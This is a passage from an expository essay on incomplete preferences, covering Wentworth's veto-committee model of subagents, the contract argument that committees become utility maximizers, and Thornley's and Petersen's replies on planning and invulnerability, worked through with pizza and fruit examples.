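Such a committee exists for any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options. One way to build it is to make every weak utility function a member. If the agent prefers its current option to a new one, every member objects to the swap. If the agent doesn't rank the two, some weak utility function ranks the current option higher, so at least one member objects. The committee therefore swaps only when the agent would.

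Usually a smaller committee is enough. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences. It is called a dimension because each option can be drawn as a point, with one coordinate for each member's utility. The agent prefers one option to another when the first option's point is at least as high in every coordinate and higher in at least one. The four pizzas have order dimension 2, since a single member would rank every pair.

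Some preferences need large committees. Suppose there are ten toppings and twenty pizzas. Ten of the pizzas have a single topping, each a different one, and the other ten each leave out a different topping and have all the rest. The agent prefers one pizza to another only if the first has all of the second's toppings and at least one more. It therefore doesn't rank the pizza with only olives against the pizza with everything except olives, so some committee member must value the olive-only pizza more.

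No member can value both olives alone above everything except olives and ham alone above everything except ham. Everything except olives includes ham, so the member can't value it below ham alone. Likewise, everything except ham includes olives, so the member can't value it below olives alone. The member would then have to value olives alone above itself, which is impossible. The same is true of any two toppings, so the committee needs ten members for these twenty pizzas.

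Yet ten members, one for each topping, are also enough for all 1,024 pizzas that ten toppings allow. The number of members needed depends on how much structure the preferences have. A mind can imagine a vast number of situations, and unless its preferences sort them along relatively few dimensions, the committee would need more members than a brain could hold. Wentworth notes that with infinitely many options, a committee may need infinitely many members.

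### Hidden state

Wentworth wants incomplete preferences mainly because they can describe path dependence. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. We can't predict what the traveller will do just from knowing they are in New York. We can fix this by splitting New York into two states, "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia". The preferences then depend only on the state, because the state includes the history.

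The traveller can't move directly from one New York state to the other, so has no preference between them. The same is true of any system with hidden state, meaning internal variables that affect its choices but that it can't choose. Once we include those variables in the state, the system's preferences are incomplete. If they have no cycles, we can represent them by a committee as before.

The reverse doesn't hold, because a system with a committee may still be exploitable. The agent with cyclic preferences over fruit, for example, pays $3 to get its own cherry back. If we include the number of past trades in its hidden state, it never returns to the same full state. Its preferences over full states then have no cycle, so a committee can represent them, but the agent has still lost $3 to the merchant. To rule out exploitation, we have to compare what the agent visibly owns before and after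 the trades, regardless of any change in its hidden state.

### Markets and the missing representative agent

Financial markets are Wentworth's main example of hidden state. They are hard to exploit, yet he argues that a market in general has no utility function, because its choices depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders. A market may hold different portfolios on two days with the same prices because wealth has moved to traders with different preferences.

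Suppose Ann buys only apples, Ben buys only bananas, and each fruit costs $1. If they have $1 each, they buy one apple and one banana. If Ann has $1.50 and Ben has 50 cents, they buy one and a half apples and half a banana. The market buys a different bundle even though the prices and the total budget are the same.

A single shopper with a utility function could do this only if the two bundles were equally good. Two further purchases rule out any such explanation:

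- Ann has $3, Ben has $1, and each fruit costs $1. The market buys three apples and one banana for $4, although one apple and two bananas would have cost only $3. A shopper who always likes more fruit must prefer the first bundle, since they could have had the second and still had a dollar left for more.
- Ann has $1, Ben has $6, apples cost $1 and bananas cost $3. The market buys one apple and two bananas for $7, although three apples and one banana would have cost only $6. By the same reasoning, the shopper must prefer the second bundle.

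No utility function over bundles of fruit allows both. But a merchant can't use the contradiction as a money pump. Ann would veto a swap from the first bundle to the second, because she would lose two apples, and Ben would veto the reverse.

For any fixed division of wealth, this market does behave like one shopper. If Ann always has a share s of the money, the market buys whatever maximizes

s log(apples) + (1 − s) log(bananas).

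Anything that changes s gives the market a different utility function, and betting can change s. Suppose Scott wants only apples and thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, while Kay wants only bananas and thinks the chance is 10%. Each starts with $100 and bets by the Kelly rule at even odds, and each fruit costs $1. If the coin lands heads, Scott has $120 and Kay has $20, so they buy 120 apples and 20 bananas. If it lands tails, they buy 80 apples and 180 bananas.

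When both bettors wanted money, an observer could treat their shares of the wealth as the beliefs of a single Bayesian, because the coin flips that transferred money between the bettors were also evidence about the coin. The flips aren't evidence about which fruit is better, so learning doesn't explain why the pool spends more of its money on apples after heads.

In economics, a representative agent is a single consumer whose choices would match those of a whole market. W. M. Gorman showed in the 1950s that total demand is independent of who has the money only if everyone would spend an extra dollar in the same way. This is a restrictive condition, and Ann and Ben don't meet it.

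Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, use a stricter definition. Their representative agent must value each total outcome at a weighted average of the utilities that people get from their own parts of it. Such an agent exists only if everyone's utility is linear in what they receive and other restrictions hold. This rules out common utility functions such as the logarithmic one, even though a pool of Kelly bettors, who have logarithmic utility, makes the same bets as one Bayesian. That Bayesian only has to match the pool's bets, not average the bettors' utilities. Wentworth's claim is about a market's choices, so the fruit market supports it more directly than this theorem does.

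### Incomplete preferences before Wentworth

Doubts about completeness are as old as the modern theory of expected utility. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, quote von Neumann and Morgenstern, who thought it "very dubious" that the axiom was a suitable idealization. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory that drops it. He considered all the axioms unrealistic as descriptions of people, but he found only completeness hard to accept as a standard of rationality.

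Wentworth wrote that he knew of no standard term for a weak utility function, but Aumann's theory already used such functions, which agree with every preference the agent has and add others. One of Aumann's theorems was false as first stated, but Aumann (1964) showed that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or if the preferences satisfy a stronger continuity assumption.

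The closest forerunner of the veto committee is a theorem that Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok published in 2004. It concerns preferences over lotteries, and it replaces the single utility function with a set of them. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, states the condition and extends the theorem. An agent likes lottery p at least as much as lottery q exactly when

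the expected value of u under p ≥ the expected value of u under q, for every utility function u in the set.

If there are finitely or countably many possible outcomes, such a set exists if and only if the preferences satisfy reflexivity (the agent likes each lottery at least as much as itself), transitivity, independence and a continuity condition. These are essentially von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms without completeness. If the set contains only one utility function, the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximizer.

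The proof is geometric. By independence, the comparison between p and q depends only on how much p raises or lowers the probability of each outcome relative to q. The changes the agent accepts form a convex cone, because if it accepts two changes, it also accepts their sum and any positive multiple of each. For a given utility function, the changes that don't lower expected utility form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A convex cone that includes its edges is exactly the intersection of the half-spaces that contain it. There is therefore a set of utility functions such that the agent accepts a change exactly when the change lowers expected utility under none of them.

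Economists had a committee theorem for lotteries 15 years before *Why Subagents?*, which deals only with outcomes that are known for sure. Wentworth's contribution was to use the committee to explain path dependence and to suggest that its members might be real.

A committee of expected utility maximizers can prefer a lottery to what it has without preferring any of the lottery's possible results. Suppose one member's utility is the number of pepperoni pizza slices the committee has, the other's is the number of mushroom slices, and the committee has one slice of each. Someone offers to replace them with a coin flip between four pepperoni slices and four mushroom slices. Both members agree, because each expects two slices of their favourite kind instead of one. But each would veto trading the current slices for a certain four of the other member's favourite kind.

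Preferring the coin flip violates a principle called Negative Dominance, which says that if you prefer one lottery to another, you should prefer at least one possible result of the first to at least one possible result of the second. The coin flip is a reasonable compromise between two people, but it is harder to justify for a single mind. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options, the principle conflicts with independence. Anyone with such preferences who accepts Negative Dominance therefore has to reject independence, and also the model of an agent as a committee of expected utility maximizers, which satisfies independence.

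### A trader who takes the other side

*Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* (Wentworth, 2019) shows that every logical inductor's prices are also the prices of some market that contains all the efficiently computable traders, even if the inductor does not produce those prices by simulating traders.

The proof starts with one trader, T, and a given sequence of prices. Wentworth adds a second trader, M, who takes the other side of every trade T makes. When T buys three shares, M sells three. Their orders always cancel, so the market clears at the given prices.

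So far this works for any prices, but M has a limited budget. M loses whatever T gains, so M does worst in the world where T does best. If T buys a share of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, M will eventually run out of money, whatever its budget, and nobody will be left to take the other side of T's trades.

Now suppose nobody can exploit the prices. T has a budget of $5, so it can't lose more than that. If its possible gains were unlimited, T would be exploiting the prices, so they must have a limit, say $8. M takes the other side of T's trades, so it can never lose more than $8, and if it starts with $9 it can keep doing this forever. M's losses therefore stay bounded exactly when T can't exploit the prices.

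To include every efficiently computable trader, Wentworth has M take the other side of their combined orders and requires their budgets to add up to a finite amount. This limits the traders' combined losses, but M needs a limit on their combined gains. Infinitely many limited gains can add up to an unlimited total, so the traders' stakes must also shrink fast enough down the list to keep the total limited. We can choose such stakes because the theorem claims only that some suitable market exists.

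Wentworth adds that simulating such a market isn't the only way to build a logical inductor. A commenter on his post points out that even the original algorithm doesn't contain such a market, because the trading firm apparently has nobody on the other side of its trades. The commenter accepts that we can add a counterparty, since doing the opposite of an efficiently computable trader is also efficiently computable.

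The theorem also doesn't determine what M would do at other prices. If M took the other side of T's orders at every price, the market would clear at every price and so wouldn't pick out the prices it is supposed to represent. But the theorem does usefully describe unexploitable prices as those at which someone with a finite amount of money could take the other side of every trade forever.

### Does a committee on paper mean subagents inside?

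Wentworth concludes that we can often model a real system with a committee instead of a single utility function. He proposes that human behaviour approximates the choices of a committee of utility maximizers, and suggests that the argument gives a theoretical basis for the idea that humans have many subagents that negotiate with each other. If an AI could work out a person's preferences from a complete brain scan, he would bet on it finding several optimizers rather than one.

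However, the committee theorem doesn't show that the members exist, just as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't show that an agent calculates expected utilities. It also doesn't determine a unique committee. The pizza agent's two weak utility functions also form a committee with vetoes. One gives plain cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both toppings 3, and the other gives pepperoni 2 and mushroom 1, with the rest unchanged. This committee accepts and refuses the same swaps as the committee of the pepperoni member and the mushroom member, although each of its members likes both toppings.

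The two committees can respond differently to lotteries. Suppose someone offers to replace a pepperoni pizza with a 70% chance of both toppings and a 30% chance of plain cheese. In one committee, the pepperoni member's expected utility would fall from 1 to 0.7, so that member vetoes the offer. In the other, the gamble gives each member an expected utility of 2.1, which is more than the 1 and 2 they get from pepperoni, so both accept.

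Even complete information about a committee's choices among lotteries doesn't fully determine its members' utility functions. Suppose we add a third member whose utility is the average of the other two's. It never objects to anything that both of them accept, so we can't tell from the committee's choices whether it is there. Leonetti describes the set of utility functions as "essentially unique", which allows for additions of this kind.

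Preferences can also be incomplete without anything like a subagent. Leonetti notes that the set of utility functions is also commonly read as describing one person who is unsure of their future tastes. He also gives the example of a car buyer who has to weigh price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), each individual has several utility functions in mind and reserves judgment when they conflict. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006) lists three reasons to drop completeness: an observer may know only some of a person's preferences, the person may be unable to make fine distinctions, or there may be several decision makers who disagree.

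These explanations lead to different predictions. A person who is unsure of their future tastes can wait and find out, whereas real subagents might make a deal with each other. Wentworth's retraction in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) relies on such deals, so it applies most directly to systems whose members can make them.

Having real subagents also isn't enough to make a system safe from exploitation. Suppose three members vote on fruit by majority rule. From best to worst, the first ranks them apple, banana, cherry; the second banana, cherry, apple; and the third cherry, apple, banana. A majority prefers the apple to the banana, the banana to the cherry, and the cherry to the apple, like the agent that paid $3 for its own cherry. Each member has a utility function, but without vetoes a merchant can take the group's money by leading it through this cycle of trades.

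Leonetti proves a theorem that covers such cases. Suppose an agent's preferences satisfy independence and rank every lottery at least as high as itself, but need not be complete, transitive or continuous. We can still describe them with groups of utility functions, where the agent accepts a swap if each group contains at least one function whose expected utility doesn't fall. Majority rule among three members is an example, with each pair of members' utility functions as a group. So utility functions can describe even some preferences that a merchant can pump. Wentworth's committee avoids being pumped because its members can veto trades.

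Whether the parts of a person's mind have vetoes is a question for psychology. In the comments on *Why Subagents?*, one reader suggests that a majority or plurality of subagents may decide what reaches consciousness, and that people who struggle with weakness of will seem to have groups of subagents fighting for control. Another replies that a mind doesn't need literal unanimity to resemble a committee with vetoes. In some situations, certain subagents may be strong enough to block a decision, and the resemblance holds if we consider only those subagents.

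A better argument for real subagents might come from evolution. If a mutation changes what one member of a veto committee wants, the result is still a veto committee and still can't be exploited. A mind with some other design might avoid cycles only through a lucky arrangement of its parts, which most mutations would upset, so natural selection could improve a committee more easily. But this is speculation about how minds evolve, and the committee theorem doesn't support it.

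### Adding uncertainty

Wentworth's argument covers only choices between outcomes that are known for certain. At the end of *Why Subagents?* he conjectured that it extends to uncertainty. If so, a path-dependent system that nobody can exploit would behave like a committee of Bayesian utility maximizers, each with its own probabilities and utility function. He called this "a wide-open problem" that he hadn't started to work on.

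Part of the answer already existed, at least for an agent that has no hidden state and compares options once. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem covers lotteries with known probabilities. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane went further in 1995 and represented incomplete preferences by a set of pairs, each made up of a probability distribution and a utility function. We can think of each pair as a Bayesian committee member. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* describes a later representation of the same kind by Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni.

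Nau found that representing preferences by such pairs alone requires strengthening the usual axiom that tastes don't depend on the state of the world. When he only removed completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty, he got a set of functions that score each outcome separately in each state. At least one of these functions is a proper pair, but in others the value of an outcome may depend on the state, so beliefs and tastes can't be separated.

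Scott and Kay's purchases of fruit show what such a mixed function looks like. The pool bets and buys exactly like one agent that maximizes the sum of two scores:

- after heads, 0.6 log(apples) + 0.1 log(bananas);
- after tails, 0.4 log(apples) + 0.9 log(bananas).

Apples have six times the weight of bananas after heads, but less than half the weight of bananas after tails. So we can't write the two scores as the probabilities of heads and tails multiplied by one utility function for fruit. We can describe the pool as two ordinary Bayesians, or as one agent whose taste in fruit depends on how a coin lands.

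None of these theorems settles Wentworth's conjecture. They include neither hidden state nor exploitation. They also assume independence, while a proof of the conjecture would have to show that a system that violates independence can be exploited. The usual money-pump arguments for independence need extra assumptions, which a path-dependent system may not satisfy.

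## Will subagents make contracts that turn them into one utility maximizer?

Four years after *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth withdrew its main claim. A committee whose members all have vetoes never makes a series of trades that leaves it with a loss, but it can pass up gains that every member would like. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with David Lorell, argues that the members should agree in advance to waive some of their vetoes. Each contract fills a gap in the committee's preferences, and once no remaining contract would help everybody, the committee has a utility function. The philosopher Elliott Thornley and the economist Sami Petersen replied that an agent can get the same gains without filling the gaps in its preferences if it plans ahead.

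### Gains that vetoes block

The argument came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (Soares, 2023) combines part of a public debate between Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, with a conversation between Wentworth and Soares the next morning. Soares wrote all of it in his own voice, and Wentworth said it did not misrepresent his views in any important way.

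Alice and Bob own peppers and mushrooms. Someone offers them two deals. In the first, Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first deal and Bob vetoes the second. If they had accepted both, Bob would have as many mushrooms as before and Alice would have two more peppers. She could then give one to Bob, leaving each with one more pepper than they started with.

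Wentworth took such refusals as proof that a group of agents is not itself an agent. Soares replied that people who want peppers will find a way to make the side payment, even if somebody tries to stop them. Some gains don't need a side payment. Suppose a coin flip decides whether Alice and Bob will be offered a deal that gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, or the same deal with the roles reversed. If they agree beforehand to accept either deal, each expects to gain $499,999.50.

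Soares also had an answer to the puzzle about hidden state. A market whose preferences about fruit seem to change may have stable preferences about who gets which fruit, which an observer who counts only the totals would miss. This removes some of the apparent inconsistency but doesn't fill the gaps in the market's preferences, because Alice and Bob's deals already specify who gets what, and the pair still refuses both.

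Wentworth accepted the point for clever participants who can make deals, but kept a narrower claim about systems that exist today. The pancreas and the thalamus won't make side deals to trade energy, and even the best financial markets consist of people who coordinate badly. He would still bet that "nobody can pump resources out of it" describes most humans better than "it never passes up a sure gain".

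### A contract about pizza

*Why Not Subagents?* illustrates the idea with a committee of its two authors, John and David, who share a pizza. Sometimes someone offers to replace their pizza with a randomly chosen one, and they accept only if both prefer the new one.

Both like cheese least and sausage most, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So if they start with a mushroom pizza, they can't get to pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both would rather have pepperoni.

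In the contract, John agrees not to veto swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees not to veto swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Their joint ranking is then complete: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

Suppose they start with cheese and get two offers, each equally likely to be any of the five pizzas. The table gives their utilities and the chance of ending up with each pizza.

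| Pizza | David's utility | John's utility | Chance without a contract | Chance with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 1/25 | 1/25 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 4/25 | 3/25 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 6/25 | 7/25 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 5/25 | 5/25 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 9/25 | 9/25 |

The contract changes the result of only two of the 25 possible pairs of offers. If they are offered mushroom and then anchovy, they now end up with anchovy instead of mushroom, which is worth 2 more to David and 1 less to John. If they are offered anchovy and then pepperoni, they now end up with pepperoni instead of anchovy, which is worth 1 less to David and 2 more to John. The probability of anchovy stays the same, while that of mushroom falls by 1/25 and that of pepperoni rises by 1/25. Each man's expected utility rises from 67/25 to 68/25.

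### Drawing lots

The contract works well for both John and David because the two kinds of swap are equally likely. Suppose instead that out of every ten offers, one is mushroom, two are anchovy, four are pepperoni and three are sausage. The chance of mushroom followed by anchovy is then 2/100, and the chance of anchovy followed by pepperoni is 8/100. Under the same contract, John's expected utility would rise by 14/100, but David's would fall by 4/100, so David wouldn't sign.

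Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing the contract. John waives his veto for certain, and when they sign, they draw lots to decide whether David waives his. If the chance that David must waive his is 1/4, each of the two swaps has a 2/100 chance of happening. Anchovy is again as likely as it was without a contract, pepperoni's probability rises by 2/100, mushroom's falls by 2/100, and each man gains 2/100.

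John and David need to randomize only when the plain contract would make one of them worse off. Otherwise, randomizing only changes how they divide the gain. For example, with three offers instead of two, and all pizzas again equally likely, the plain contract raises David's expected utility by 4/125 and John's by 10/125. If David instead waives his veto with probability 7/9, each gains 6/125. Both men are better off with either contract than with none, so they still have to agree on which one to use.

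### From contracts to a utility function

Preferences are strongly incomplete if there are three options A, B and C such that the agent prefers B to A but doesn't rank C against either. For John and David, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. No utility function fits such preferences, even if we read "no preference" as "equally good". Anchovy would need the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, but pepperoni must have a higher utility than mushroom.

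*Why Subagents?* describes an agent that doesn't rank pepperoni pizza against mushroom. If its four pizzas are the only options, its preferences are only weakly incomplete, because we can give pepperoni and mushroom the same utility. Adding money to the options makes the incompleteness strong, since the agent won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, even with an extra penny.

The first half of the general argument covers strongly incomplete preferences. The members can add a preference for C over A with some probability, and a preference for B over C with another probability. Raising the first probability makes C more frequent, and raising the second makes it less frequent. Both effects are continuous, so some pair of probabilities, not both zero, leaves C as frequent as before. The system then ends up with B more often and A less often, which all the members want.

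Second, suppose the preferences are not strongly incomplete. Then the options fall into groups where the agent has no preference between options in the same group, and for any two groups, it prefers every option in one to every option in the other. We can number the groups from worst to best and use those numbers as utilities. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the members always have a reason to sign another contract until the system has a utility function.

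One commenter objected that a randomized contract can itself miss sure gains. In the version with uneven offers, the pair has a three in four chance of trading mushroom for anchovy and then refusing pepperoni. Wentworth answered that he didn't claim to have found the best contract. He argued that if strongly incomplete preferences always leave room for improvement, they can't be part of the best strategy, whatever it is.

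But a complete ranking of pizzas doesn't make an agent an expected utility maximizer. An agent might rank the five pizzas as the contract does and judge every gamble by its worst possible result. It would then refuse to exchange a mushroom pizza for a 99% chance of sausage and a 1% chance of cheese. It would also violate the independence axiom, because it prefers pepperoni to mushroom but is indifferent between an even chance of pepperoni or cheese and an even chance of mushroom or cheese. When a reader asked about independence, Wentworth replied that he hadn't looked into it much.

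The members could extend their contracts to cover gambles. If they kept signing contracts until no plan, randomized or not, would help one of them without hurting the other, the pair would maximize some weighted sum of their expected utilities. In the version with three offers and lots, for example, the pair maximizes twice David's utility plus John's, which gives anchovy and pepperoni the same score. This assumes that each member maximizes expected utility and that the pair should judge gambles as its members do.

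### What could stop the members from signing?

Wentworth and Lorell say their argument isn't fully rigorous, and they list several assumptions. John and David are short-sighted when they trade, since they never accept a worse pizza in the hope of a better one later, yet they think ahead when they sign a contract. This makes more sense if someone else thinks ahead for them, such as a designer who fixes a system's preferences before using it. Evolution or neural network training might play the same role.

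The contract also assumes that a pizza's value stays fixed. If vegetarians nearby would trade a sausage pizza for a mushroom one, John and David should value a mushroom pizza for what they can trade it for, and that value falls as the time for trading runs out. They would then need to agree on a policy for changing circumstances instead of a fixed ranking. If their beliefs about future offers differ, they may not find odds that both accept, although people who disagree can sometimes make bets or buy insurance instead.

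Finally, the bargaining has to succeed. Suppose one member of a committee values a pepperoni pizza at $10 and a mushroom pizza at nothing, and the other has the opposite tastes. A coin flip decides which pizza they get. Someone then offers to swap it for the other kind and pay each member $1, but either member can veto the swap. If both keep their vetoes, each expects $5 worth of pizza. If both waive them before the flip, each expects $6 in pizza and cash. If only one waives, that member expects 50 cents and the other expects $10.50. So each member is better off keeping the veto, whatever the other does.

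This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the members need some way to hold each other to the deal. Soares expects sufficiently clever agents to cooperate even without enforcement. Parts of the same mind may find this easier than strangers do, because they deal with each other repeatedly and may be able to read each other's intentions. But the veto model doesn't imply that the parts can cooperate this way, so this is an extra assumption.

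Another commenter points out that contracts may take substantial resources to make, and that private information can prevent efficient deals even when they take none. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know privately how much they value a good, no voluntary procedure without outside money can guarantee that they trade whenever both would benefit. John and David have the same kind of problem if each can exaggerate his dislike of the other's favourite pizza.

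Some swaps may never be available. If nobody will ever give John and David pepperoni in exchange for anchovy, David has nothing to offer John in return for waiving his veto. Irreversible changes have this effect because nobody can undo them. Wentworth accepts that in such cases the system may be merely indifferent between its old preferences and more complete ones.

The argument also assumes that the members care only about what they end up with. Before a child is born, its parents may have no preference between the children they might have. After the birth, they wouldn't exchange their child for a different one plus a dollar, and they wouldn't want to become people who would. The parents have no reason to see their refusal as a mistake, even though an outsider might say they are passing up a sure dollar.

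Wentworth and Lorell challenge economists who say that markets have no representative agent by asking, "why aren't you rich yet?" If the traders in a market would all gain from a contract that completes the market's preferences, someone could arrange it and charge a fee. This challenge has some force when contracts are cheap, but when they are expensive, a market could go without a representative agent indefinitely without anyone missing an easy profit.

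### Looking ahead instead of signing

In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that the post considers only one way to act on incomplete preferences. He calls it the myopic veto rule, because the agent lets each of its utility functions veto a trade without looking ahead. He agrees that this rule can lead to bad results, but blames the rule rather than the incomplete preferences.

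His alternative is the Caprice Rule, named after a similar rule that the philosopher Brian Weatherson proposed for people with several probability functions. An agent that follows it compares whole sequences of trades. It rejects a sequence if another available sequence has a result that is at least as good according to every utility function and better according to at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

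Suppose an agent with both David's and John's utility functions has a mushroom pizza. It knows that it can swap this for anchovy, and then anchovy for pepperoni. It won't keep the mushroom pizza, because both functions rank pepperoni higher. So it takes the anchovy, and then either keeps it or swaps it for pepperoni. The agent needs no contract to avoid being left with mushroom, and it still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

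An agent that doesn't foresee the second offer may keep its mushroom pizza and miss the pepperoni. Thornley compares this with failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. The agent never finds out what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

Wentworth replied that foresight isn't the main difficulty, because an agent can think carefully about the future and still not know which trades it will be able to make. He suspected that the Caprice Rule looks good only because philosophers test such rules on small decision trees, diagrams of a few known choices in which most trades can't happen.

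Thornley answered by treating an uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose the agent plans to trade the anchovy pizza for pepperoni if anyone offers, and the chance of an offer is r. By John's utility function, taking the anchovy is worth 1 + 2r and keeping the mushroom pizza is worth 2. By David's, the values are 3 − r and 1. If r is at least 1/2, the rule requires the agent to take the anchovy. If r is smaller, the two functions rank the options differently and the agent may do either. The rule therefore still works under uncertainty, but the agent has to compare complete plans for what it would do in each possible future.

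Thornley also doubts that avoiding bad results implies utility maximization, even for a designer who chooses a short-sighted agent's preferences. He imagines two equally likely situations. In one, an agent that chooses A misses the chance of something better than A, and in the other, an agent that chooses B misses the chance of something better than B. Whether the designer makes the agent always choose A, always choose B, or choose at random, the agent goes wrong half the time. Wentworth remarked that the agents in Thornley's counterexamples are indifferent to completing their preferences, never opposed to it. Thornley agreed that this indifference "remains an issue", since an agent that doesn't mind losing the gaps in its preferences may not keep them.

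### Petersen's theorem

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) formalizes this reply. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences can never compel it to accept a sure loss. An agent is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, even when its preferences would allow it to. An agent with both properties is invulnerable. A committee with vetoes is unexploitable but not opportunistic.

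The agent's preferences may be incomplete and intransitive. They only have to satisfy a weaker condition named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura: if the agent likes each option in a chain at least as much as the next, it can't strictly prefer the last option to the first. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* notes that this condition holds exactly when some complete and transitive ranking extends the preferences.

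The rule builds on strong maximality, an earlier rule by the philosopher Richard Bradley. The agent first eliminates every option that it likes strictly less than another. It then eliminates any remaining option that it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one. The options that survive are strongly maximal. Petersen's own rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, permits a plan at a given point in a decision tree just in case:

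- the plan is strongly maximal among the plans available at that point, and
- no other plan that is strongly maximal at that point was more choiceworthy earlier.

One plan was more choiceworthy than another at an earlier time if it was acceptable then and the other wasn't. The second clause only narrows down the plans that satisfy the first, so the rule never requires an agent to choose something it likes less than an available alternative.

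The main theorem is about agents that plan by backward induction, working from the last choices in a finite decision tree to the first. Let n be any point before the end of the tree, and let n′ be a point that immediately follows it. For any plan at n that is consistent with reaching n′, their planning rule permits the plan at n if and only if it permits the rest of the plan at n′.

The theorem also assumes that the agent values a plan that depends on a chance event by weighting what the plan would do after each result by that result's probability, and that its preferences between plans don't change as it moves through the tree. Petersen gives the agent a single probability distribution, so the gaps in its preferences come only from its tastes. The agent then never has to abandon a plan it rightly accepted and never comes to accept one it had rightly rejected, so Petersen concludes that it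 is invulnerable.

A similar theorem holds for agents that choose the best-looking plan afresh at every point, if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent would do after it. The theorems put no limit on the size of the tree, which answers part of Wentworth's complaint about small examples. Petersen also has a paper, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

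The rule's second clause makes the agent's choices depend on its earlier ones. Suppose an agent can't rank a pepperoni pizza against a mushroom pizza, even when one comes with an extra dollar or two. On Monday it can have a pepperoni pizza, or a mushroom pizza and $1. On Tuesday it can have a mushroom pizza, or a pepperoni pizza and $1. If it chooses the pepperoni pizza on Monday and the mushroom pizza on Tuesday, it gets one of each and no money, when it could have had one of each and $2. So an agent that chose the pepperoni pizza on Monday must take the pepperoni pizza and $1 on Tuesday, although it could have chosen either option if Tuesday's offer had been the only one.

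Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher who has written a book on money pumps, objects to policies of this kind. On Tuesday, the agent can no longer get Monday's mushroom pizza and dollar. Nothing still available is better than the plain mushroom pizza, so he sees no reason for the agent to refuse it. His own money pump against incomplete preferences relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen.

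Anyone who accepts this principle has to reject Petersen's rule. But the principle is substantive, and an agent that keeps track of its past choices and avoids a foreseeable loss doesn't look obviously irrational. The usual veto rule also depends on history, since what the agent already has determines what it will accept, so Petersen's agent differs only in having to remember more.

### Does following a plan complete the preferences?

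Wentworth later objected to Petersen that the agent still ends up behaving as if its preferences were complete. It chooses a plan at the start, and from then on it acts like an agent with a complete ranking that happens to favour that plan. On this view, the gaps in its preferences close immediately instead of gradually.

Petersen answered that an arbitrary choice doesn't reveal a preference. A hungry and thirsty mule may be unable to rank hay against water. Once it starts walking, we can predict which one it will reach, but if we put it back at the start, it might go the other way. Petersen therefore looks at which options the agent could acceptably have chosen at the start, and says its preferences become more complete only if repeated choices shrink that set.

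We can check both claims using John and David's two offers. Suppose an agent has both men's utility functions and must decide at the start which vetoes to waive.

| Vetoes waived | Expected utility for David | Expected utility for John |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67/25 | 67/25 |
| John's only | 69/25 | 66/25 |
| David's only | 66/25 | 69/25 |
| Both | 68/25 | 68/25 |

Petersen's rule forbids the first plan, because waiving both vetoes is better for both men. It permits any of the other three, and each of those fits some utility function over pizzas. If only John waives his veto, for example, the function can rank pepperoni and anchovy equally, both above mushroom. No utility function fits the first plan, which the contract argument also rejects.

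Suppose the same two offers come on both Monday and Tuesday, the agent foresees this, and the utilities add across the two days. If the agent waives only John's veto on Monday and only David's on Tuesday, each man expects a total of 135/25. Waiving both vetoes on both days would give each 136/25. So an agent that waived only John's veto on Monday cannot waive only David's on Tuesday without leaving both men worse off than they could have been. The more of its future the agent foresees, the more its early choices commit it to a consistent way of weighing the two utility functions. If Tuesday's offers come as a surprise and the agent treats them as a new problem, it can weigh the utility functions differently each day, though this leaves both men slightly worse off.

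Wentworth is therefore right about behaviour within a future the agent foresees. An observer who watches the agent carry out a good plan can usually describe it as maximizing a utility function. But *Why Not Subagents?* drew the stronger conclusion that a strategy which misses no gains implies utility maximization, and Petersen's theorem shows that the agent's preferences needn't be complete. At the start, no single utility function explains why all three plans are acceptable while some slightly worse versions of them are not.

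Petersen has partial results for surprises. If new choices appear but no new outcomes, the agent's choices stay as arbitrary as before. If new outcomes appear, Petersen sorts all outcomes into classes, so that the agent can compare two outcomes exactly when they are in the same class. Choice then stays arbitrary among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. This second result assumes that there are no chance events and that comparability is transitive. John and David's pizzas don't meet the last condition, because they can compare anchovy with cheese and cheese with mushroom, but not anchovy with mushroom.

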